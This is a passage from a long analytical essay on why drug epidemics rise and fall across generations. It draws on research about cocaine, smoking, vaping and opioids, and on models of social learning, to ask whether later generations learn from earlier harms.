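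Other evidence fits the idea that seeing addicts deters young people. Moore and Pacula found that the average age of people entering American treatment programmes for cocaine rose by about 0.6 years every year between 1992 and 2002, while it did not change for people entering treatment for alcohol and other drugs. If the same cocaine users had kept returning and no one had joined or left, their average age would have risen by one year every year. It rose by more than half that much, so few young people can have been joining them.

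Something similar happened with heroin in Chicago, where the number of people starting the drug peaked around 1949. The number of older offenders then grew as the original users aged, and researchers argued that recruitment was already falling before the police responded in force. But heroin also became weaker and more expensive during the 1950s. The ageing population of users shows that fewer people were starting, but potential users could have stayed away because they had seen the harm heroin did or because of its lower strength and higher price.

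Epidemics can also subside without anyone learning. In Australia, a heroin shortage that began in late 2000 raised the price of a pure dose by about 400%, and opioid deaths fell. Moore and Pacula conclude that little definitive evidence exists about why drug epidemics end. They add that the models, even when they match the data, explain very little about why real buyers and sellers enter or leave a market.

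Several of the simplifying assumptions are also doubtful:

- Light users may recruit fewer people than the models suppose. Most research finds that friends influence each other's drug use, but a study of college roommates, whom the college had paired at random, found no significant effect on illicit drugs.
- Teenagers may judge a drug mainly by what it does to people of particular ages. *A Scoping Review of Drug Epidemic Models* describes a 2004 model by Almeder and colleagues in which recruitment depends on age. According to Moore and Pacula, taking age into account reproduces more features of the cocaine epidemic.
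- Knowing about the harm may not be enough. In an economic model of opioid use by Strulik, a community starts out believing that prescription painkillers are not very addictive. Under some conditions, heavy use continues after people learn the truth.
- Users' own experience can change how likely they are to continue or quit, while the basic model keeps these rates fixed. University of Amsterdam's *New model shows how addiction spreads and how people break free* (2025) describes an attempt to combine the spread of drug use between people with the struggle between reward and self-control within each person.

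### When the lesson goes out of date

A society can remember a harm and still be unprepared for the next epidemic if the product has changed. Hawre Jalal and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh analysed 661,565 American overdose deaths between 1979 and 2017. The epidemic began abruptly among Baby Boomers, shifted towards younger ages in Generation X and reached new heights among Millennials. Each later generation could have learned from the deaths of the one before, but the drugs kept changing, so lessons about an earlier drug may have been of little use.

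If 2% of lessons go out of date each year, 60% will still be correct after 25 years (0.98 multiplied by itself 25 times). If half go out of date each year, only about three in 100 million will still be correct. Forgetting reduces protection further. If a society keeps 29% of its memory over 25 years, and 60% of what it remembers is still true, it has 17% of its original protection.

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model of cultural evolution that shows when it makes sense to learn from elders. Some people in the model work out the best behaviour for themselves, and others copy a member of the previous generation. The world occasionally changes, and then the old behaviour no longer works. Suppose the right behaviour is worth B, and working it out reduces that gain by C, while copying doesn't reduce it. People who work it out always gain B − C. If u is the chance that the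 world has changed since the previous generation, someone who copies a person who worked it out then gains B(1 − u) on average. Copying is therefore better only if u is smaller than C/B.

At 2% a year, u is about 40% over a 25-year generation, so copying is better than finding out for yourself if finding out would use up more than 40% of the benefit of knowing the answer. At 50% a year, u is almost 100%, so copying is better only if finding out would use up nearly all of that benefit.

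This supports learning from elders about drugs more than it may seem to. Finding out for yourself whether heroin is addictive can kill you, while someone who avoids a drug that has become safer usually loses little, so it makes sense to heed a warning even if it might be out of date. The greater danger is that an old lesson makes a new product look safe, for example if people who have learned to fear needles assume that a pill must be harmless.

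Rogers also found that copying does not make a population better off on average. As more people copy, they become more likely to copy someone whose information is second-hand and old, so copying spreads only until those who copy do no better than those who learn for themselves. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson later showed that copying can benefit everyone if people do it selectively, for instance by relying on their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copying others when it is not. A generation that respects its elders' warnings but also checks them should therefore do better than one that only obeys or only experiments.

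It also matters whom people copy. In a 2008 model by Richard McElreath and Pontus Strimling, copying parents could be the better strategy in a stable environment, but people who copied other adults recovered faster when the environment changed quickly. Recent information is also more useful when conditions change quickly. If half of all lessons go out of date each year, a quarter are still correct after two years. For products that change within months, as AI models do, a friend's recent experience is therefore far more useful than a parent's memories.

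These models describe evolution in general and were not fitted to data on drug use. In them, the world also changes regardless of what anyone has learned. But companies and drug dealers may change a product because customers have become wary of it. Lessons would then go out of date fastest when most people had learned them.

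## Did later generations learn to refuse cigarettes?

Cigarettes are Graham's main example of a society developing antibodies, and later generations of Americans did come to refuse them. In 1965, 42.4% of adults smoked, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Patterns of Tobacco Use Among U.S. Youth, Young Adults, and Adults*. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) put the figure at 9.1% in 2025. The FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey* (2026) put smoking among middle and high school students at 1.4%.

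Learning to refuse cigarettes took much longer than learning to refuse crack, partly because smoking does its damage slowly. Lung cancer mostly kills people between 50 and 80, so a teenager in 1930 could see many smokers but few deaths obviously caused by smoking.

### The rise and fall of smoking

Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, the peak year, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking Prevalence and Lung Cancer Death Rates*. Men took up the habit first. Many men born between 1901 and 1910 started smoking around 1915 to 1920, while women born in those years started about ten years later and in much smaller numbers. The Institute reconstructed this history from national surveys between 1970 and 1987 that asked people when they had started and stopped smoking. The table shows the highest share of each birth cohort that smoked at any one time.

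| Born | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1901–1910 | 61.8% | 25.4% |
| 1921–1930 | 66.1% | 42.5% |
| 1941–1950 | 52.3% | 39.3% |
| 1951–1960 | 39.6% | 33.6% |
| 1961–1970 | 32.4% | 29.2% |

The youngest cohort was only 17 to 26 years old at the last survey, so its peak may have been a little higher. Women's smoking was highest in the cohort born between 1931 and 1940, at 43.9%.

The Surgeon General's figures come from later work by the Yale biostatistician Theodore Holford, whose method corrects for smokers who died before anyone could survey them. The figures show that more than three-quarters of men born between 1915 and 1925 smoked at age 30. The peak smoking rate fell with each later cohort of men until those born around 1970, then stayed at about 30% for men born over the next two decades.

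Teenage smoking rose again in the 1990s, to 37.7% of high school boys and 34.7% of girls. These students had grown up with health warnings on every packet, and many of their grandparents' generation had already died from smoking. By 2011 the figures had fallen to 19.9% and 16.1%. Something other than knowledge of the harm must have caused at least part of this rise and fall, because that knowledge did not disappear and return in so short a time.

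### Adults quit before children stopped starting

In 1950, research teams in the United States and Britain published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. White men began to quit in large numbers in the mid-1950s, but black men did not until the mid to late 1960s. Holford, Levy and Meza (2016), in *Comparison of Smoking History Patterns Among African American and White Cohorts*, also found that quitting increased across many birth cohorts at the same time, in the 1950s and early 1960s. This period effect began before the government had done much to discourage smoking.

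Later cohorts also quit earlier in life. The National Cancer Institute compared three cohorts of men whose smoking rates had peaked at between 62% and 66%. At ages 55 to 64, 45.0% of those born in 1901–1910 still smoked, compared with 39.8% of those born in 1911–1920 and 32.5% of those born in 1921–1930.

Smokers' earlier deaths explain little of this fall. In life tables from the period, a male smoker aged 32 had an 80% chance of reaching 60, and a non-smoker had a 93% chance. If 66% of a cohort smoked at 32 and nobody quit, deaths alone would reduce the share who smoked to about 63% by age 60. In the cohort born in the 1920s, the share had roughly halved by that age, so most of the fall must have come from quitting.

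Girls were slower to refuse cigarettes. Holford and colleagues found that a girl's chance of starting to smoke began to fall only among those born after 1960. Those girls reached their mid-teens in the second half of the 1970s, about 25 years after the cancer studies. The fall in peak smoking rates among women born in the 1940s and 1950s may therefore be due more to quitting than to fewer girls starting.

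In its first 25 years, the decline therefore came mostly from existing smokers quitting in response to news about their own health, rather than from later generations learning to refuse cigarettes. Their quitting may still have helped the next generation, since children who rarely see adults smoking have less reason to think it is normal.

### Who learned first after 1964?

On 11 January 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report on smoking and health. Most laws against smoking came later, so the report's early effects can help show what information did by itself.

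*Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health* (Aizer and Stroud, 2010) used records of about 50,000 pregnant women, nearly half of them smokers, from a study at 12 American hospitals between 1959 and 1966. Before the 1964 Surgeon General's report on smoking, women who had not finished high school were only about five percentage points more likely to smoke than those who had. Immediately after the report, women with more education cut down, while smoking among women with less education continued to rise. These changes offset each other, so total smoking hardly changed.

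The women's blood levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, showed the same pattern, so it did not arise because educated women were more likely to lie about smoking once they knew it was harmful. Differences in income or cognitive ability did not explain it either.

Learning also depended on whom people knew. The gap in smoking between women with more and less education grew three times as fast where the two groups were most segregated. Educated women may have told each other the news about smoking, or found it easier to quit when fewer of their friends smoked.

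The education gap in smoking during pregnancy kept growing until the mid-1980s, then shrank to its 1960s level by 2006. The gap in knowledge followed a similar path. In 1957, people with more education were no more likely than others to believe that smoking caused heart disease. By 1969 they were much more likely to, and the difference was largest in 1981. If this was one lesson spreading through society, it took more than 40 years to reach people with more and less education about equally.

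Other researchers have found less evidence of a turning point in 1964. De Walque (2004), whose work Aizer and Stroud cite, used smoking histories that people recalled between 1978 and 2000 and found no sudden break that year. A study of cigarette sales found no decline after the report. These results are compatible with Aizer and Stroud's, because opposite changes in two groups would not show up in total sales. Pregnant women also had an extra reason to act on the report, which linked smoking to low birth weight. The report probably sped up learning that had already begun. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% by 1968, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

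Studies by Kenkel and by Meara found that differences in knowledge explained little of the gap in smoking between more and less educated people, and that people with more education responded more strongly to what they knew. Education may not have caused the gap, because another study found that people who went on to get more schooling already smoked less at 17. De Walque replied that much of the gap comes from quitting, which usually happens long after people leave school.

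This is good evidence that people can learn to avoid a product without a tax or a ban. But these people learned from scientists who had counted deaths, and newspapers and broadcasters spread the findings. Nobody could have reliably worked out the link by watching a few elderly relatives, some of whom would have smoked for 60 years without getting cancer.

### How much did taxes and laws contribute?

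Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets in 1965, and they appeared in 1966. A ban on television advertising followed in 1971. The Surgeon General reported on the dangers of second-hand smoke in 1986, and in 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled with manufacturers, who agreed to limit marketing aimed at young people. States and cities also raised taxes and banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. WTOP's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026) credits the decline in smoking to taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and changes in what people found socially acceptable.

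Researchers have tried to separate these causes with SimSmoke, a computer model that predicts how many people would smoke under different policies. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* estimated the effect of the policies Brazil adopted between 1989 and 2010. In the model, smoking fell from 35.4% of adults to 16.8%, but would have fallen only to 31.0% if policies had stayed as they were in 1989. Policy therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the fall (14.2 of 18.6 percentage points). Higher prices alone reduced smoking by 27%, the largest effect of any policy. Smoke-free laws and marketing restrictions each reduced it by about 8%, and health warnings and media campaigns by about 4% each.

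That would leave learning with a small role, but the model can't establish this because its designers assumed the effect of each policy before running it. The plausible range for the total effect in Brazil is 28% to 66%. *The Kentucky SimSmoke Tobacco Control Policy Model* estimated that policies adopted since 1993 had cut smoking by about 23% by 2018, but its predicted 38% fall in smoking among men between 1996 and 2017 was larger than the 21% fall recorded in one large survey. Learning and policy also overlap, because warnings and campaigns work partly by teaching people about the harm.

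The dates partly support Graham's view that customs had to change first. Most restrictions on where people could smoke came after the number of smokers had fallen a good deal. The evidence on second-hand smoke gave non-smokers their own reason to want these restrictions.

But Congress required warnings when more than four in ten adults smoked. Americans had smoked a record 523 billion cigarettes in 1963 despite the "cancer scare", according to a newspaper report quoted in The Pump Handle's *Public health classic surgeon general's 1964 report on smoking and health* (2012). By then, though, most people believed smoking caused cancer. Brazil likewise began tightening its policies when about a third of adults smoked. Legislators seem to need the public to accept that a product is harmful, which can happen decades before people change their habits. The early laws were also weak, since a warning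 label puts no burden on smokers, and they may have made it easier to pass stronger ones.

### How manufacturers responded

Cigarette companies had strong reasons to slow this learning. The Clinical Times' *Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* describes how they spent more than a decade before 1964 funding their own research and presenting the link with cancer as unresolved. Brown & Williamson, a cigarette manufacturer, wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies did not have to persuade people that smoking was safe, because doubt gave smokers who wanted to continue and legislators who wanted to avoid a fight a reason to wait for more evidence.

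The companies also changed the cigarette. From the 1950s they promoted filters, which seemed to solve the problem scientists had just found. Later they sold "light" cigarettes, which had tiny holes around the filter. When a testing machine drew on one, air came in through the holes and diluted the smoke, so the machine recorded less tar. Smokers got much more tar than the machine recorded, because they covered the holes with their fingers or lips and inhaled more deeply to get the nicotine they were used to. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about these products, among other things.

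Tobacco companies aimed light cigarettes at people who had learned that smoking was dangerous. Smokers who worried about cancer could switch to them instead of quitting, a reason to buy them that people who knew nothing about cancer didn't have. People were right about the danger, but knowing about it left them open to a product that appeared safer.

Menthol cools the throat and masks the harshness of smoke, which makes it easier for beginners to continue past their first few cigarettes. Congress banned other cigarette flavours in 2009 but left menthol on the market.

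### Did the lesson carry over to vapes and pouches?

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that users inhale. They became the most common tobacco product among American students in 2014. By 2019, 20% of middle and high school students had used one in the past 30 days, according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. This generation had largely rejected cigarettes, but its aversion to smoking did not extend to every way of taking nicotine.

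If the lesson was that nicotine is addictive and the companies selling it want lifelong customers, the fifth of students who vaped had missed it. But they could have learned that inhaling smoke causes cancer and still vaped, because e-cigarettes do not burn tobacco. Graphic warnings about lungs and tumours teach the danger of smoke much better than they teach the risk of addiction or the companies' motives.

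Vaping has since fallen sharply, to 5.2% of students in 2025. Use of any tobacco product, which in the survey includes e-cigarettes and pouches, fell from 23% in 2019 to 7.2%. Students who still vape are often heavily dependent, with 27.5% vaping every day. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also notes that there was no significant fall between 2024 and 2025. American final-year students disapprove of vaping almost as much as of smoking. In 2024, 88% disapproved of smoking a pack a day and 81% disapproved of regular nicotine vaping, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Personal Disapproval of Drug Use Among 12th Graders in the US*.

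Nicotine pouches have not replaced vapes on nearly the same scale. In 2025, 1.7% of students had used one in the past month, about the same as the year before, although use among high school students had risen since 2022. Xinhua reported in *Australian teens use multiple nicotine products* (2026) that 3.5% of 1,848 Australian students aged 14 to 18 had tried pouches. Of these students, about 65 in all, 82% had also vaped and 71% had smoked, which suggests that pouches mostly attract teenagers who already use nicotine. But that group is small, and pouches are still new.

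People disagree about what regulators should conclude. Bentley (2026), in *Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows*, argues that bans on flavours are unnecessary because young people are using less even though flavours are everywhere. The decline does show that flavours alone can't keep youth vaping high, but a ban might still have an effect, since 89% of students who vape use flavoured products. Glantz (2026), in *2025 NYTS highlights problems with FDA's permissive policy toward e-cigarettes*, analysed the same survey and also found that youth tobacco use was declining, but considers the FDA too permissive. Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer (2026), in *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025*, note that manufacturers keep introducing new brands and flavours in violation of federal rules. The FDA has since authorised some flavoured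 e-cigarettes (ABC News, *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping*, 2026), so the 2025 figures cannot show the effect of that decision.

The best argument for vaping is that it replaces smoking. Smoke causes most of the disease from cigarettes, and Cochrane reviewers, who pool the results of clinical trials, have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do. The timing of the decline in American smoking also fits. Adult smoking fell from 42.4% to 18.1% in the 47 years to 2012, then halved again in the next 13 as e-cigarettes spread. If vaping had mainly led teenagers to cigarettes, smoking among high school students should have risen, but it fell to 1.8%.

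Other things changed in those years, including a rise in the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2019, so vaping cannot explain all of the fall in smoking. To the extent that it does, people were switching products. They may well live longer as a result, while remaining addicted to nicotine.

Low youth smoking rates may also exaggerate how many people have refused cigarettes for good, because some teenagers who do not smoke today will start in their twenties. *Racial, Ethnic, and Education Differences in Age of Smoking Initiation* (Harlow, McConnell and colleagues, 2023) reports that among young adults who smoked, the share who had started as adults rose from 20.6% in 2002 to 42.6% in 2018.

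### Smoking outside the United States

Other rich countries have had similar declines, often with women following men. In Australia, *Birth-cohort estimates of smoking initiation and prevalence in 20th century Australia* (Vaneckova, Wade and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of smokers was up to 37.7 percentage points higher among men than women born between 1910 and 1919. In Norway, 70% of men and 66% of women born in 1950 had smoked daily at some point. *Age- and sex-specific smoking trends by birth cohort in Norway, 1978–2024* found that these shares fell in later cohorts, but that women born between 1960 and 1975 were more likely than men to have smoked daily. Those women grew up after men had been dying of lung cancer for decades, but seeing that harm evidently did not put them off smoking as much as it might have.

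*Smoking prevalence and attributable disease burden in 195 countries and territories, 1990–2015* found large reductions in smoking among young men in highly developed countries, but almost no change from one birth cohort of men to the next in countries at a middle level of development, where daily smoking among men was highest. The World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 billion people used tobacco, roughly one adult in five, down from 1.38 billion in 2000.

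By 1990 the evidence that smoking causes cancer was 40 years old and available to any government. Countries where cigarettes became common later could have learned from the United States and Britain and skipped much of the epidemic, but most did not, which suggests that knowing what had happened to earlier users was not enough. Brazil shows that a middle-income country can move faster, since smoking there roughly halved in about 20 years, but it had adopted strong policies.

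### How long did it take, and how many people died?

Large numbers of American boys were smoking by about 1920. Researchers established the link with lung cancer about 30 years later, and the government published its report 14 years after that. Adult smoking did not fall below 10% until 2024, roughly a century after cigarettes became common among young men and 74 years after the cancer studies. Graham's figure of about 100 years is therefore reasonable for the whole process, though most of that time passed between good evidence and widespread refusal.

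Holford's team estimated that the decline in smoking prevented about 8 million premature deaths in the 50 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. Holford (2024) explains in *Cigarette smoking focus* that the researchers compared actual smoking with a hypothetical history in which people of each age kept starting and quitting at pre-1964 rates. According to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago*, the decline prevented 31% of the early deaths that would otherwise have occurred. About 18 million Americans must therefore still have died early from smoking in that period (8 million is 31% of about 26 million).

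The benefits also came late. Only 11% of the expected deaths were avoided in the first decade, and even between 2004 and 2012 the share was 48%. This was partly because people who had smoked for decades remained at risk after they quit. When a product kills slowly and a society reacts only after seeing deaths, many more deaths will follow even after it reacts.

The estimate of 8 million lives saved is based on the assumption that tobacco control caused every change in smoking after 1964. But white men had been quitting since the mid-1950s and would probably have continued without new laws. The figure therefore combines the effects of policy and learning, and it can't be used to work out how many lives each saved.

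### Banning sales by year of birth

Some governments have tried to end smoking without relying on each generation to learn. They ban shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born after a set date, so the minimum age rises by one year every year. Existing adult smokers can still buy cigarettes. Unlike an ordinary age limit, the ban also applies to people who would otherwise start smoking in their twenties.

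In 2022 New Zealand passed the first national law to ban tobacco sales to everyone born from a set year onwards, in this case 2009. A new government repealed it in early 2024, before the ban had begun. The British government introduced a bill with the same cut-off later that year. In the Maldives, a ban covering everyone born from 2007 onwards took effect in November 2025.

It is too early to know whether these laws reduce smoking. People below the cut-off may get cigarettes from older friends or illegal sellers, and enforcement will become more awkward when shopkeepers have to distinguish a 40-year-old from a 41-year-old. A new government can also quickly repeal such a law, as happened in New Zealand, even though the country had one of the lowest smoking rates in the world and customs there had already turned against cigarettes.

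## Why did mass opioid addiction return after a century?

Mass opioid addiction returned to the United States in the 1990s because doctors stopped believing a lesson their profession had learned about 80 years earlier. The first epidemic had ended partly because a new generation of doctors prescribed morphine cautiously. Patients had relied on that caution, and most knew too little to protect themselves when doctors abandoned it.

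### How doctors caused and ended the first epidemic

Doctors began injecting morphine, the main active ingredient of opium, with hypodermic needles on a large scale in the 1860s and 1870s. Morphine quickly relieved almost any pain, and doctors could cure few of the diseases that caused it. In *Dark Paradise*, a history of American opiate addiction, David Courtwright identified treatment by physicians as the leading cause of addiction in the nineteenth century. *A Cohort Theory of Drug-Death Epidemics*, an online essay that quotes the book at length, reports that he found estimates ranging from a simple majority to 99% for the share of opium and morphine addicts who could trace their addiction to a doctor. Courtwright himself estimated that addiction peaked in the 1890s at no more than 4.6 people per thousand.

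Doctors kept prescribing opioids freely for decades despite repeated warnings. The profession changed largely because older doctors were replaced by younger ones who had trained after the dangers were well known and practised what Courtwright called "narcotic conservatism". The older addicts, some of whom had become dependent during the Civil War, gradually died. Doctors also had new alternatives, such as aspirin, which went on sale in 1899.

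A federal law of 1906 made manufacturers list opiates on the labels of patent medicines, and the Harrison Act of 1914 restricted who could sell them. By Courtwright's figures, addiction was already declining before either law, which fits Graham's view that customs change first. But the customs that changed here were those of doctors, who learned to prescribe opiates more cautiously. Much of the decline among patients came from addicted patients dying rather than from patients learning to avoid the drugs.

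### How medicine lost the lesson

Doctors remained cautious about opioids until the 1980s, and often withheld them even from people dying of cancer. The campaigners who began pressing for better pain treatment therefore had a good case. They then extended it to people with chronic pain, who might take opioids for years, although very little evidence supported it for these patients.

They relied partly on a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1980. Porter and Jick had examined the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one opioid, and found only four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. But these patients took the drugs in hospital, where staff controlled every dose, so the figure couldn't show how often people taking pills at home for months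 would become addicted.

In 2017 Leung and colleagues published a study in the same journal of 608 citations of the letter. Of these, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Many of the people citing it had probably never read it. Alan Rogers's model of copying describes this danger, in which more and more people copy information that nobody has checked. Leung and colleagues counted citations and could not tell how many prescriptions resulted from them.

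*Opioid Epidemics* (Strulik, 2019) lists other steps toward wider opioid use. A 1986 paper by Portenoy and Foley, based on 38 patients, suggested that long-term opioid treatment carried little risk of addiction. In 1997 two American pain societies endorsed opioids for chronic pain. Insurers also began to pay a larger share of the cost, which made the drugs cheaper for patients.

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Each tablet held a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and released it over about 12 hours. Purdue's sales staff told doctors that slow release made the drug less addictive, but users could crush a tablet and take the whole dose at once. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misrepresenting the risk of addiction. By then doctors were prescribing far more opioids. The amount prescribed per American adult rose from the equivalent of 134 milligrams of morphine in 1992 to 1,011 milligrams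 in 2011.

Forgetting explains only part of the return. No doctor practising in 1996 had seen the first epidemic, which may have made the profession easier to persuade. But doctors still knew that morphine and heroin were addictive. They came to accept exceptions for patients in real pain and for tablets that released the drug slowly. Smokers who switched to light cigarettes believing they were safer made much the same mistake.

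### What was the lesson worth once the drug changed?

From about 2010, American institutions began to relearn the lesson. States passed laws against clinics that sold prescriptions, doctors prescribed less, and Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush. These changes protected people who had never taken opioids, but came too late for those already addicted. On the street, heroin cost about a tenth as much as pills of the same strength. In one survey that Strulik cites, 94% of illicit opioid users said they used heroin because pills were far more expensive and harder to get. Deaths from heroin rose about fivefold between 2010 and 2016. Another study found that after the new OxyContin tablet was introduced, deaths from pills fell and deaths from heroin rose, with no change in the total.

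Dealers then replaced heroin with fentanyl, which is about 50 times as potent and therefore much easier to smuggle. *Fentanyl–Antibody Interaction as a Novel Strategy against Opiates and Opioids Abuse* reports 3,105 deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, in 2013, 28,466 in 2017 and 76,226 in 2022.

Young Americans became less likely to misuse opioids during most of this period. *Trends in Opioid Misuse Among Individuals Aged 12 to 21 Years* compared people who turned 12 in different years. At 17, those who turned 12 in 2008 were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to have misused opioids in the past year than those who turned 12 in 2002. Those who turned 12 in 2014 were another 3.4 points less likely, but that comparison is less certain because the survey changed its questions in 2015.

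The earlier of these gaps may be a sign of learning. It opened between 2007 and 2013, when the total amount prescribed was still near its peak, so tighter prescribing doesn't obviously explain it. But doctors may have cut back on prescriptions for teenagers first, and teenagers were also turning away from alcohol and cigarettes.

More young people died despite this restraint, whatever its cause. MPR News (2025) reports research by Noa Krawczyk showing that deaths from fentanyl alone nearly quadrupled among people aged 15 to 24 between 2018 and 2022. *Racial/Ethnic and Regional Disparities in Opioid-Involved Overdose Deaths among Children and Adolescents*, which covers Americans under 20 up to 2020, found that deaths involving prescription opioids were falling by about 8% a year and those involving heroin by 23% a year, while deaths involving synthetic opioids were rising by 48% a year.

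Some of those who died had no chance to apply what they knew. Dealers press fentanyl into tablets that look like ordinary medicines, and Child Trends' *Youth Overdose Death Rate Trending Below Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2026) notes that young people may buy them on social media without knowing what they contain. A teenager who would never touch heroin could die from what looked like a prescription painkiller. Even among young people who know what they are buying, attitudes "tend to be drug-specific," as Lloyd Johnston observes in a remark Clark quotes.

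*Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), allows a rough comparison between the benefit of fewer users and the cost of a stronger drug. The researchers treated opioid deaths as the product of three numbers:

Deaths = people using opioids × overdoses per user × chance that an overdose is fatal

There were 496,716 opioid deaths between 2016 and 2023. One study estimated that another 109,783 people would have died if the number of users had stayed at its 2016 level instead of falling, and that 260,024 fewer would have died if fentanyl had been involved in no larger a share of overdoses than in 2016. The spread of fentanyl therefore killed more than twice as many people as the fall in users saved. Learning accounts for only part of the 109,783, because tighter prescribing, treatment and earlier deaths also reduced the number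 of users. The estimates are rough, since the survey they rely on misses many users and the three numbers probably affect one another.

### Which generations died?

If later generations had been learning to avoid opioids, their opioid death rates should have been lower than those of earlier generations at the same age. *Increasing prescription opioid and heroin overdose mortality in the United States, 1999-2014* (Huang, Keyes and Li, 2018) separated the effects of age, period and birth cohort, and compared each cohort with people born in 1977 and 1978. People born between 1947 and 1964 had a higher risk of dying from both prescription opioids and heroin. For prescription opioids, the risk was 27% higher among those born in 1955–56. Risk was lower among people born in the following years, but heroin risk rose again among those born between 1979 and 1992, and was 23% above the comparison group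 for those born in 1989–90.

The older and younger groups were dying from different drugs. *Baby Boomers and Millennials Face Heightened Risk for Opioid Overdose*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, reports that after 2010, death rates from prescription opioids rose fastest among people from their late forties to their sixties, while heroin deaths rose fastest among people in their twenties and thirties. *The Burden of Opioid-Related Mortality in the United States* found that opioids caused 20% of all deaths among Americans aged 25 to 34 in 2016, up from 4.2% in 2001.

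*Changing Dynamics of the Drug Overdose Epidemic in the United States, 1979-2016* (Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues, 2018) analysed 599,255 accidental overdose deaths. The curve for each drug was irregular, but the death rate for all drugs together followed a smooth exponential curve for 38 years, growing by about 7.7% a year and doubling about every nine years. The first half of that period came before the opioid epidemic.

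This is hard to reconcile with the idea that societies become more resistant to drugs in general. Whenever deaths from one drug levelled off, deaths from others rose enough to keep the total growing. But Jalal and colleagues could not explain why such different epidemics added up to a smooth curve, and a good fit does not show that the epidemics had a common cause. The researchers expected the growth to continue for several more years, and it did, until deaths began to fall in 2023.

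*Age and generational patterns of overdose death risk from opioids* (Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues, 2020) followed each birth year separately. A cohort's opioid overdose death rate rises and then falls as its members age, and the rise was faster for each successive cohort. UPMC's *Drug Use is Transmitted from Old to Young* (2020) adds that the risk began to climb at younger and younger ages. Donald Burke, the senior researcher, compared this to an infection passing from older people to younger ones. On that view, older users encouraged more young people to use drugs than they deterred. Death rates can't show whether this is right, however, because a cohort with fewer users can still have more deaths if the drug is stronger.

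Studies of the number of new addicts would be a better test, but they disagree. *Global and regional burdens of opioid use disorder from 1990 to 2021* found that the worldwide risk of developing opioid addiction rose in later birth cohorts. *Trend analysis and future projections of global burden of opioid use disorder* found that the risk fell steadily in cohorts born after about 1920. Both used age-period-cohort models, so different assumptions may explain the disagreement.

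### Can high use outlast the false belief that caused it?

Strulik's model shows how a community could learn the truth about a drug and still not return to its earlier level of use. People in the model decide whether to take opioids for pain, and those who do then find out how susceptible they are to addiction. Susceptibility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the values Strulik chose for illustration, people who took the drug continue using it if their susceptibility is greater than:

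3.33 × (0.15 + 0.1s)

Here 0.15 is the burden of continuing, and s is how strongly the community disapproves of addiction, from 0 to 1. When disapproval is strongest, the threshold is 0.83, so 17% of those who took opioids become addicted. With no disapproval, the threshold drops to 0.5 and half become addicted.

Disapproval depends in turn on how common addiction is:

Change in s = s(1 − s)(1 − λu)

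In this equation, u is the share of people who are addicted and λ measures how easily addiction changes attitudes. If u is below 1/λ, disapproval grows. Above that point, so many people have an addicted relative or friend that disapproval begins to collapse, which causes more addiction.

The epidemic starts when people begin to greatly underestimate how addictive a new painkiller is. Putting Strulik's values into the equations gives these results.

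| Stage | Take opioids for pain | Share of them who become addicted | Share of everyone addicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false belief, with strong disapproval | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| During the false belief, after disapproval collapses | 49% | 50% | 25% |
| After the belief is corrected | 12% | 50% | 6% |

No more people take opioids for pain than before, so people do respond to the correction. But three times as many are addicted as at the start, because nobody disapproves any longer. When Strulik also allowed for people taking opioids for pleasure, the number starting the drug stayed higher too.

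This is nearly the opposite of Musto's hypothesis that the sight of addicts puts others off drugs. Both are plausible. Young people in Manhattan mostly saw crack users as strangers on the street and despised them, whereas many opioid addicts were patients, relatives and colleagues. Strulik cites a survey in which 46% of American adults said a family member or close friend had been addicted to drugs. Treating heavy users could remove a deterrent in the original model by Behrens and colleagues, but in Strulik's model it helps to rebuild disapproval.

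The model's numbers are invented, and the only lasting outcomes it allows are total disapproval or none. The fall in opioid misuse among teenagers after 2007 suggests that American communities are not permanently trapped. Strulik's argument may apply better to particular towns, where a large share of people became addicted, than to the whole country.

### Why are fewer people dying now?

American overdose deaths peaked at nearly 110,000 in 2022, according to Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026). They fell to 105,007 in 2023 and 79,384 in 2024. Jennings (2026) reports in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that the CDC's provisional estimate for the year to March 2026 is nearly 68,000, about 9,500 fewer than the year before. Deaths fell in 842 counties but rose in 430. The national total is now slightly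 lower than in 2019 but about four times as high as in 1999.

#### A weaker supply

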